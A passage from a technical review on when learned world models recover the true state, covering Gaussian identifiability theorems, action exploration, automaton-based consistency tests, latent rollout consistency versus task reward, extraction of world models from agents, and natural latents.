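The policy data violate several assumptions at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of non-normal variables. The wrist spent much of its time near its two limits. The shoulder could turn all the way round, and since angles of 10° and 370° give the same image, no encoder can output a linear function of the total angle turned. The joints also moved at different speeds. The correlation between a joint's angle and its value two steps later was 0.999 for the shoulder and 0.996 for the wrist. If the angles were normal, the square of the shoulder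 angle would have a correlation of about 0.998, which is higher than the wrist's, so the equal-speed condition fails. The encoder lost the wrist angle almost completely. At 32 steps the condition holds, and the encoder recovered much of the wrist angle.

The lower score in the second condition may partly reflect unfamiliar poses. Klindt and colleagues scored every encoder on randomly drawn poses, which resemble the training data in the first condition but not in the second. Scoring the second group of encoders on held-out policy data would show how much of the gap remains when the poses are familiar.

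They also planned by drawing a straight line between the encoded start and goal. With the encoder trained on random poses, the paths were about as short as straight lines between the true joint angles, while the encoder trained on policy data produced detours. They advise collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk. Near a hazard, this has the same drawback as random commands.

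An encoder with too few outputs also loses part of the state. With eight latent variables and only four outputs, the encoder kept four directions of the state almost intact and discarded the rest, for an overall R² of 0.49. Klindt and colleagues do not know what determines which directions the encoder keeps, so a small encoder might drop one that a specification needs. An engineer can detect a shortage of outputs by adding more until they no longer all carry equal, uncorrelated variation. In both simulated settings, this change appeared as soon as the number of outputs exceeded the true number of latent variables.

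### Adding actions

To predict the effect of an action, a model needs a predictor that takes both the encoded state and the action as input. LeWorldModel, which extends LeJEPA to control, has such a predictor. Klindt and colleagues found in simulation that adding a predictor without actions barely changed recovery of the true latent states. But they had no proof that recovery is preserved, because a flexible predictor could in principle compensate for a distorted encoder.

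Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, give conditions that rule this out and also determine the effect of actions. Their world follows

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + ξₜ,

where aₜ is the action and ξₜ is normal noise that is independent of the current state and action. The state has a standard normal distribution at every step, state and action are jointly normal, and each observation reveals the state. The encoder's outputs must be exactly standard normal, and the predictor must be continuous and flexible enough to represent the best possible prediction.

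If two margins are positive, every optimal model satisfies

ẑ = Qz and F(ẑ, a) = QAQᵀẑ + QBa,

where F is the learned predictor and Q is a rotation or reflection. The same Q appears in the state and the transitions, so the parts of the model are consistent with one another, as Kori and Russo require.

Let S be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. Its eigenvalues are the shares of variance that the current state and action can predict in different directions. The **state margin** is the smallest eigenvalue minus the square of the largest. As in the passive theorem, the proof uses Hermite polynomials to show that the predictable share is at least the smallest eigenvalue for a linear feature and at most the square of the largest for a nonlinear one.

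| Eigenvalues of S | Least predictable linear feature | Upper limit for nonlinear features | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.81 | −0.31 |

In the first case, every direction of the true state is more predictable than any nonlinear feature, so the learner keeps both variables. In the second case, the square of the first variable might be more predictable than the second variable, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

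Recovery may still succeed when the margin is negative. A variable and its square are not jointly normal, so the exact constraint excludes that pair of outputs. The limit for nonlinear features also assumes that the predictor receives the true state, but it receives only the learned one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the error changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero, which is consistent with a positive margin being sufficient but not necessary for recovery.

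The margin depends on the policy as well as the machine. A controller that cancels every deviation within one step makes Az + Ba zero, so the next state is pure noise. All eigenvalues of S are then zero, and the encoder can't learn anything from predicting the next state.

The second margin, the **action margin**, is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the action given the state. It measures how much the action varies in its least varied direction for a given state. If it is zero, some effects of the actions remain undetermined.

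### A controller that never experiments

Suppose z is the temperature of a motor and a is the current it draws, both in standardised units. The next temperature is 0.5z + 0.4a plus noise. The controller sets a = z, perhaps to make up for the lower efficiency of a hot motor. Three models then fit the logs equally well.

| Model of the next temperature | Prediction when a = z | Prediction for z = 1 and a = 0 |
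|---|---|---|
| 0.5z + 0.4a (true) | 0.9z | 0.5 |
| 0.9z | 0.9z | 0.9 |
| 1.3z − 0.4a | 0.9z | 1.3 |

The second model predicts that switching off the current makes no difference, while the third predicts that it heats the motor. More logs from the same controller would not help to choose between the models, because for a policy a = Kz the data determine only the sum A + BK. The ambiguity remains even with no hidden common cause, and even if the encoder has recovered the temperature perfectly.

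A little random variation in the current solves the problem in theory. If the controller uses a = 0.995z + 0.1η, where η is standard normal noise, the action margin is 0.1² = 0.01. This is positive, so the optimal model is unique. But a model that ignores the current and predicts 0.898z is almost as accurate, with a mean squared prediction error of 0.1936 compared with 0.192 for the true model. Ignoring the current adds 0.0016 to the error in the logs. It would add 0.16, or 100 times as much, if the current varied around 0.995z with variance 1 instead of 0.01.

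Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. If the action margin is m, then for any δ, some predictor has excess error δ on the logged policy and error δ/m under such varied actions. The factor 1/m is 100 with exploration noise of 0.1 and 4 with noise of 0.5. The result shows that an error of this size is possible, but training won't necessarily produce it, and other predictors could do worse.

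One remedy is to greatly reduce the error on the logged policy. In ordinary regression, the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so offsetting a factor of 100 takes about 100 times as much data. A verifier therefore cannot rely on low prediction error on held-out logs alone.

The theorem guarantees the right prediction for every state and action, including extreme ones. The guarantee assumes normal distributions, which give every combination some probability, and unlimited data, which would eventually contain examples close to every combination. A finite log might contain no examples of large currents at low temperatures.

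Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with two-dimensional states and actions, four nonlinear observation maps and 100,000 transitions per run. They varied the exploration noise while keeping the overall distribution of actions the same. Without noise, predictions were accurate for the policy's own actions but poor for others, and training did not recover A and B separately. More noise improved both the predictions for other actions and the recovery of A and B. The encoder's error was low at every noise level.

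They then used each model to choose among 210 action sequences of six steps, picking the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to a goal. The chosen sequences often ended far from the goal when there was little exploration noise, but this error nearly disappeared with enough noise. The simulations satisfied the linear and Gaussian assumptions, so they confirm the role of action variation but do not show how well the method works on a real machine.

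When training is imperfect, Zhang and colleagues bound the average transition error in terms of the predictor's error, and the encoder's excess loss divided by the state margin. A margin of 0.04 multiplies the encoder's contribution by 25. The bound contains a constant they do not calculate and applies only to the logged policy, so it does not give an engineer a number to use in a safety proof.

### Are real latent states Gaussian?

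Klindt and colleagues concede that observations alone can't settle this question, and point out that the same is true of linear ICA's assumption of non-normality. They offer two arguments for assuming normality. First, the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance, so it adds the least extra structure. Second, variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small effects, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution by the central limit theorem.

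Both arguments are weak for many of the variables in safety specifications. A joint angle between two stops is not a sum of many independent effects, and a fault flag has only two values. The entropy argument also depends on what we assume is known. If we know only that an angle lies between two stops, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy.

They also reply that the approximate theorem does not need these arguments. But that theorem allows for imperfect training only within the Gaussian world, and the paper's appendix describes normal latent variables as essential to the proof. Their tests with other distributions are better evidence that moderate departures from Gaussian latents can be harmless.

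One could also make each variable normal with a monotonic transformation, which exists for any continuous distribution. The theorem would then apply if the transformed variables also changed linearly. However, the learned state would be a rotation of the transformed variables, so a linear readout would no longer give the joint angles in degrees. Similarly, if the physical variables are normal but correlated, like load and sag, the standard normal state consists of uncorrelated combinations of them, and the physical variables are known only up to an invertible matrix.

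*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to latent variables on curved spaces, such as angles that wrap around, and finds that the special role of the normal distribution does not carry over to all of these spaces. In its experiments, encoders preserved paths through the latent space when the target distribution matched the shape of that space, and distorted them when it did not. The paper therefore recommends choosing a target that reflects the geometry of the latent variables, which requires the engineer to know that geometry in advance.

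The remaining assumptions also restrict where the theorems apply. The map from state to observation must be invertible, but a single frame doesn't show speed, so the assumption fails if the state includes it. The dynamics must be linear, which is at best an approximation over a small range, because gravity pulls on a joint in proportion to the sine of its angle and contact with a table changes the motion abruptly. Both theorems assume unlimited data, and neither gives the number of frames needed for a given accuracy.

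## Models that predict or perform well with the wrong state

Most identifiability theorems assume that the model fits the data distribution exactly. Engineers can't check this directly, so they usually measure how well the model predicts held-out data or how much reward a controller obtains using the model.

Exact predictive equivalence, low average prediction error and high task reward are easy to confuse. A model with exact predictive equivalence gives every observation sequence its true probability. A model with low average prediction error does this approximately, and its errors in situations that are rare in the data barely affect the average. Task reward depends only on the controller's actions, which can be good even when the model's predictions are poor. The two coin-flip models show that even exact equivalence can leave the hidden state undetermined, although in some systems it determines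 the state.

### When exact prediction determines the state

A *deterministic finite automaton* has finitely many states and reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens. Its current state and the token it reads determine its next state, unless it rejects the token. In a board game, for example, the states are positions, the tokens are moves, and the automaton rejects illegal moves.

Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are allowed after both. John Myhill (1957) and Anil Nerode (1958) proved that a finite automaton can describe a set of allowed sequences if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class, so two histories lead to the same state if and only if they allow the same continuations.

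The states of this automaton are the classes. If two histories allow the same continuations, they still do after we add the same allowed token to both, so each allowed token leads from a class to exactly one class. Fewer states would not be enough, because histories that end in the same state must allow the same continuations.

A model that is right about every continuation therefore determines the smallest automaton, up to the names of its states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that being right about which tokens can come next after every history is enough. The result concerns the model's outputs, so the network may store the state in any form. Like bisimulation, the smallest automaton merges states that differ only in ways the tokens don't show.

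### Why almost exact prediction is not enough

Suppose each log of a robot's gripper begins with the token "new" or "worn", followed by eleven commands, each "lift" or "lower". A new gripper allows any sequence, but a worn gripper has a safety switch that blocks the eleventh lift in a row. The commands are random, with "lift" and "lower" equally likely whenever both are allowed.

A model that always gives each command a probability of 1/2 doesn't distinguish new grippers from worn ones. Both states allow 2,047 of the 2,048 possible continuations of eleven commands and differ only on the remaining one. The model is wrong only after ten lifts in a row, which happens in one log out of 1,024. For worn grippers, this adds an average of 0.00009 bits per command to the roughly one bit of prediction error that even a perfect model can't avoid. But a controller that always sends "lift" would run into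 the switch on every worn gripper.

Vafa and colleagues give a similar example based on the game Connect 4. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that always picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it contains no information about the board.

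They propose two tests that evaluate predictions further ahead. Both count a token as allowed by the model if its probability exceeds a threshold, which is 1% in the main experiments.

The *compression test* takes two different histories that lead to the same state. It samples continuations from the model after one history and checks whether the model also allows them after the other. The score is the share of cases without a mismatch. Sampling can miss a mismatch but can't produce a false one, so the score may be too high.

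The *distinction test* compares histories that lead to different states, using the shortest continuations allowed after one but not the other. *Recall* is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that also distinguish the histories under the model. *Precision* is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are real. The gripper model predicts the same thing after every history, so it would pass the compression test perfectly but have zero recall.

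### Taxi routes, board games and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between intersections in Manhattan. Each route lists an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "north". The true automaton has about 21 million states, one for almost every combination of current intersection and destination.

They compared three kinds of training data: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. They also trained a *probe*, a small model that reads a known quantity, here the current intersection, from the network's internal activations.

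| Training data | Valid next turns | Intersection found by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The 100% values for valid next turns are rounded, since no model was perfect. On new trips without detours, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. For the last column, the researchers replaced 10% of the model's turns with random legal ones. Replacing even 1% reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes.

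The low scores of the two models trained on shortest routes have more than one possible cause. One is a lack of variety in the training data, as with a controller that never experiments. The data contain only efficient routes, so a model that fitted them perfectly would give most detours a probability of zero, and the tests would count this as an error about the map.

Random walks cover legal routes much more broadly, so errors by the model trained on them are better evidence of imperfect prediction. These errors appear only over longer continuations. The model's compression score is 100% when tested one turn ahead and 50% when tested on full continuations. The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by the model's routes, but had to add streets with impossible directions and streets that crossed over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as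 the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Training data made a large difference for two models trained on the board game Othello. The model trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. With detours in 10% of moves, the model trained on random games still produced legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the model trained on championship games.

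The paper also tests language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that fit the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. It often gave different answers about which further statements were possible when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open. The highest compression score in the paper's results is 0.53, although its text gives the maximum as 40%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores do not describe current models.

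*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models that predict the effects of actions in text environments. It reports single-step accuracy of about 99% in structured environments such as ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. At that accuracy, if errors were independent and never corrected, about 61% of 50-step predictions would be free of errors. The survey describes a shift towards testing consistency over many steps.

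### Faithful latent world models

Physical systems rarely have a finite list of tokens, and a small error in the state can grow over time. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) define a standard for systems with continuous states, deterministic transitions and actions.

Let f be the true transition function, F the learned one and τ the map from the true state to the learned state. The model is *faithful* if

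F(τ(z), a) = τ(f(z, a)) for every state z and action a,

and τ is injective. The equation means that encoding the state and then predicting gives the same result as acting and then encoding. Without the second condition, a collapsed encoder would pass. Even a faithful model identifies the state only up to an arbitrary invertible map, so a safety specification would still need grounding.

*Latent rollout consistency* (LRC) measures how well the equation holds. Starting from one encoded state, the model predicts H steps ahead using only the recorded actions. LRC is the R² between this prediction and the encoding of what actually happened. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon, and one that always predicts the average encoding scores 0%.

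The LRC score depends on the units of the latent variables, because variables with more variance count for more. Suppose a model predicts one latent variable perfectly and another no better than guessing its average. If both have the same variance, LRC is 50%. Multiplying the second variable by ten loses no information but reduces LRC to about 1%. A score below 100% reveals an error, but comparing the scores of different models doesn't directly show which one predicts the physical state better.

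### High reward with poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three world models. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards but doesn't reconstruct observations. LeWM (LeWorldModel, the version of LeJEPA for control) learns without rewards, and a separate planner uses it.

The tasks were swinging a pendulum upright, swinging up the pole in CartPole and reaching a target with the Reacher arm. For each model and task, the researchers trained four copies from different random starts on true state vectors and another four on images. They then measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

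DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even when their latent predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. Predictions from images deteriorated faster than predictions from state vectors and approached the accuracy of a prediction that nothing changes.

The models differ most clearly in the following CartPole results. In the last two rows, the model received one image per step and the true velocities of the cart and pole. During the test, it received the velocities only at the start of each prediction.

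| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, state vector | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, state vector | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM, state vector | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

When given images and velocities, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as when given state vectors, although its 30-step predictions were nearly useless. One reason may be that its controller receives a new observation at every step, which can correct earlier errors. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that its policy and value networks (which choose actions and estimate future reward) may contain information that the latent predictor lacks. LeWM performed poorly although its 30-step predictions were good. Thirty steps cover less than a second of simulated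 time, and swinging up the pole requires a longer plan.

The test favoured LeWM in one respect, because half of its training episodes came from the same kind of random actions as the test, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts at the task. This can't explain the whole difference, since both of those models predicted much better from state vectors on the same test.

According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. This fits the results from images, but LeWM with state vectors is close to an exception, since it reached an LRC of 99.9% and solved CartPole.

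### What was missing from the learned state

The researchers trained nonlinear probes to predict positions and velocities from the latent variables. They expressed each error as a percentage of the error of a control model trained on shuffled answers. In most conditions, the errors were 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. Velocity errors were much larger for models trained on images.

Supplying the true velocities, which a single image doesn't show, raised TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC from 30% to 81%. DreamerV3's LRC instead fell from 64% to 38%, possibly because the velocities were available to only one part of the model during training. In the CartPole models, errors were largest at high speeds, where the state changes fastest, so an average over all states would understate the error there.

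In another experiment, the models received the complete CartPole state, including velocity, after it had passed through up to three layers of invertible mixing. LeWM solved the task with no mixing or one layer but failed with two, even though its input still determined the whole state. The probe's position error was about 0.5% of the control's with one layer and just over 1.5% with two, and both results would normally count as successes.

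### What probes miss

A probe examines the learned state at one moment. It doesn't use the transition model, so it can't show whether the predicted next state is right.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrate this with CartPole and a planner that uses the true simulator instead of a learned model. They then corrupt one part at a time with random noise.

| What the researchers changed | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Latent rollouts and reward |
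|---|---|---|---|
| True state as representation, noisy transitions | Perfect at every noise level | Perfect at every noise level | LRC and reward fall together |
| Invertible nonlinear mixing, noisy transitions | Poor even without noise | Almost perfect | LRC and reward fall together |
| Noisy encoder, exact transitions | Changes little with noise | Stays high | LRC collapses while reward can stay high |

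The linear probe's low score in the second row is misleading because it reflects the choice of coordinates. The score would be just as low if the model predicted perfectly.

In the third row, an encoder that looks accurate can still produce bad long-range predictions. Suppose errors grow by 10% per step, as they can near an unstable balance point. If the encoder's error is 5% of a variable's standard deviation, a probe's R² is 0.9975. After 30 steps the error has grown to 87% of the standard deviation, and if the variable's spread has not changed, the prediction's R² is only 0.24.

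Probes also don't show whether the network uses the information they find. In the taxi experiment, the probe found the right intersection in 99% of cases, but the model failed the compression test half the time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that a probe must itself be trained, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the agent, the probe or both.

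### The argument that capable agents must model the world

Richens and colleagues prove that one can compute the environment's transition probabilities from the actions of any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals. They do not examine the agent's internal variables.

The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. Every state must be reachable from every other, the transition probabilities must not change over time, and there must be at least two actions. A goal may require several subgoals in order, such as "reach state s, then take action a", and may also offer alternatives. The *depth* of a goal is the largest number of subgoals in any alternative. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

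Suppose we want to know the probability P that an action makes a motor overheat. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- start with command A, then try the action 100 times and have the motor overheat at most k times;
- start with command B, then try the action 100 times and have it overheat more than k times.

After the first command, the agent can't influence how often the motor overheats in those 100 tries. An optimal agent therefore starts with the command that belongs to the more likely alternative. If P is 0.2, it chooses B for k = 19 and A for k = 20. By varying k and watching for the switch, we can estimate P as 20/100 without looking inside the agent.

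For an agent with failure rate δ on all goals of depth up to n, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.2 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.057 for an optimal agent and 0.080 for an agent with δ = 0.5. The proof requires competence only at a small set of such choices, not at every goal.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need to learn the environment's transition probabilities, P. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for all goals about the next state without implying any useful bound on P.

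The method was tested in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to achieve.

### What the theorem recovers

The result is a table of transition probabilities between states that the person asking has already named. It does not identify variables inside the network, show that the agent uses a model to plan, or establish the direction of causation between variables that change within the same frame, such as load and sag.

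Hidden states are a harder case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and don't observe the full state, when δ is below 1/2. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and the agent must know the relevant probability to make its first choice. After that choice, it can move at random and may reach the goal without noticing.

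Cifuentes points out that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world if its goals refer only to observations. To recover a hidden fault probability from an agent, an engineer therefore needs one that is competent at goals about the fault. Checking that competence requires some way to measure the fault.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers transitions from an agent's *Q-values*, its estimates of the total future reward after each action. In a maze with one goal, these values may depend only on the distance to the goal, so actions that lead to different squares at the same distance have the same value and can't be told apart. Q-values for more goals give more information, but in finite deterministic environments almost every reward function is enough on its own. When transitions are random, each goal gives one linear equation for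 the probabilities of the next states, so recovering them without further assumptions generally takes about as many goals as states.

They also trained agents on Reacher with only four goals for the fingertip's position. The transition model they extracted was accurate enough to plan for goals not used in training, including target velocities. But the agents received the true state as input, and the theory does not cover hidden states. The extracted model was also far more accurate than the Q-values, with a normalised error of 0.00012 compared with 0.57. Some of that accuracy may come from the network used for extraction, as can happen with probes.

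### Do the findings conflict?

The findings are compatible because they concern different agents and different parts of those agents. The theorem requires competence at many long sequences of goals. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned one task per training run, so their high rewards do not meet that requirement. Their environments also have continuous states, and in the cases with the worst results the models had to infer those states from images.

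Even for a general agent, the theorem would not imply a high LRC, because it concerns what one can compute from the whole policy, while LRC tests only the latent transition model. If TD-MPC2's value network contains better information about the dynamics than its latent predictor does, Letcher and colleagues' method might extract it. Comparing the resulting model with the latent predictor would directly test Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's suggestion.

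The taxi experiment fits the argument of Richens and colleagues. If general competence requires an accurate model, an agent with an inaccurate one must fail at some goals. The models trained on shortest routes had the worst scores for recovering the map and failed when they had to handle detours.

Richens and colleagues propose extracting world models from capable agents to help make the agents safer. The states of such a model would already have names, which is an advantage, but the guarantee is weakest for rare events. If an action causes a fault with probability 0.0001, an optimal agent with n = 100 may give an estimate that is wrong by up to 0.0014, which is 14 times the true value. Reducing the error bound to 0.0001 takes goals with about 20,000 subgoals. The theorem doesn't cover a fault that can never be repaired, because the system can't return from it to its other states.

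## Two agents with the same predictions and different concepts

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) compares the latent variables of two agents, Alice and Bob, whereas the results so far compare a learned state with the true one. Both agents give every observation the same probability but may explain the observations with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variables Bob uses.

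For example, Alice could be an engineer who thinks in terms of a motor overheating, and Bob a network that predicts the same sensor readings. If her concept is a function of the network's latent variables, the network contains the information needed to apply it. This is a relation between the two models, so it doesn't by itself show that either one matches the real motor.

### Mediation and redundancy

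Split the observation into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as earlier and later readings or the readings of two sensors. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if the parts are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The latent Λ satisfies *redundancy* if either part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A small chunk of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk carry almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

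The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation in that agent's own model. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could have if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

To prove the "if" part, fix a value of Bob's latent. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent by mediation, and they are always equal by redundancy. Take any set of values, and let p be the probability that f₁(X₁) lies in it. The probability that f₁(X₁) lies in the set and f₂(X₂) does not is p(1 − p). This must be zero because the two are equal, so p is 0 or 1. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

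For the "only if" part, Bob may use the whole of X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob may instead use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which gives redundancy. Mediation must be assumed separately for her latent, because a constant is a function of every latent but explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

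If both agents have natural latents, each is a function of the other, so they differ only by an invertible map.

The present state of a hidden Markov model can take the place of Bob's latent, because it makes past and future observations independent. An engineer who predicts the observations correctly and finds a natural latent between past and future therefore knows that this latent is a function of the true state. However, the function may merge safe and unsafe states. In the fair-coin models M and N, past and future outputs are independent, so the natural latent is a constant and contains no information about the unsafe state c.

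### The approximate version

A little noise can eliminate an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of a fair bit and its copy. If a fresh coin flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the information the two bits share drops only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits. But the information that can be determined with certainty from either bit alone drops from 1 bit to zero, so no exact natural latent remains.

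The approximate theorem measures errors in bits. The entropy H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Let ε_red be the larger of H(Λ_A | X₁) and H(Λ_A | X₂), where Λ_A is Alice's latent. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other given Bob's latent Λ_B, written I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B). Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

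Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses algebra. A short argument of the algebraic kind combines two inequalities:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ H(Λ_A | X₁) + I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B)

I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₂)

The first splits the uncertainty about Alice's latent into the part that remains once X₁ is known and the part that X₁ removes. The second holds because the information X₁ gives about Alice's latent is at most the information it gives about X₂ plus the uncertainty about the latent that remains once X₂ is known.

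These inequalities require a joint distribution over both agents' latents, but each latent belongs to a separate model. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* constructs this distribution by assuming that the latents are related only through the data.

### A coin in two batches

A coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and both biases are equally likely. X₁ is 100 flips and X₂ is the next 100. Alice's latent is the bias, which satisfies mediation exactly because the flips are independent given the bias.

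We can infer the bias from one batch by choosing 0.7 when most flips are heads, 0.3 when most are tails, and either value at random when there is a tie. With 100 flips, this guess is wrong about once in 64,000 batches. It is much less reliable with shorter batches.

| Flips per batch | Wrong guesses from one batch | Uncertainty about the bias after one batch | Upper bound on uncertainty given Bob's latent |
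|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.88 bits | 1.76 bits |
| 10 | 9.9% | 0.32 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 100 | 0.0016% | 0.00006 bits | 0.00013 bits |

The last column assumes Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly. If he models the flips with a large neural network, the best possible guess of the bias from his latent variables is wrong at most about once in 16,000 times with batches of 100. With single flips, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the bias has an entropy of only 1 bit.

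Now suppose Alice's latent records both the bias and the first flip. It still satisfies mediation, but the second batch leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the first flip. If Bob's latent is the bias alone, he can guess the first flip from it correctly only 70% of the time. The two agents still give every sequence of 200 flips the same probability.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin's bias can be anything between 0 and 1, and each batch has 1,000 flips. The latent is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the latent, mostly from nearly fair coins, so the theorem's bound is 0.12 bits.

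A continuous bias is a worse candidate latent than its rounded version. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) measures redundancy error by how much a second batch of data adds to what the first reveals about the latent. A second batch of equal size halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the batches are. Angles and temperatures are also continuous, so an engineer may have to round them into categories such as "hot" and "cool". The remaining error then comes mainly from states near the boundary between categories, and that boundary may be the safety limit.

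This looser measure also allows latents with some randomness of their own. Lorell's *Redux* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that whenever such a latent exists, some function of the observations is a natural latent in the stricter sense, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Contributors have since lowered the factor to 96 and shown that it can't be below about 1.95. Even with a factor of 96, a total error of 0.01 bits could grow to almost 1 bit.

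### When the predictions differ slightly

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the agents make exactly the same predictions about the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which this assumption fails and the agents' latents differ greatly. A channel transmits a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message and Bob's is empty. Both latents have errors of only about a billionth of a bit.

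The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, while their latents differ by a million bits, so no useful general bound can depend on this divergence alone. A single use of the channel would almost certainly show which agent is right, so arguably they don't really agree. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* makes the similar point that the agents could settle such differences by experiment. In the discussion below it, Wentworth adds that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours simple programs, avoids the problem. In that version, the difference between the agents' priors is added to the error.

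Experiments help less if the agents disagree about a fault that nobody wants to cause. A network trained on logs without the fault could agree with an engineer on nearly everything observed so far and still lack her concept of the fault.

### Translating a goal into a new model

An older approach starts with two models that make different predictions. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose utility function refers to the states of its old model. When the agent adopts a better model, it has to translate the utility function.

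Both models have finitely many hidden states and use the same actions and sensor symbols. For each action, let T₀ and T₁ be the transition matrices of the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be their output matrices. De Blanc looks for a matrix φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a matrix ψ that does the reverse. He chooses them so that, as nearly as possible,

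T₁ = ψT₀φ, T₀ = φT₁ψ, A₁ = A₀φ and A₀ = A₁ψ.

This is an approximate bisimulation between the models. To predict with the new model, one can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. De Blanc measures the mismatch by summing Kullback–Leibler divergences over all states and actions, so rare states count as much as common ones, unlike in an average over logged data.

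In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five cells. A simple search from random starting values found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave the following translation. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal.

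| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal is old cell 4 | Utility if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 1/2 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

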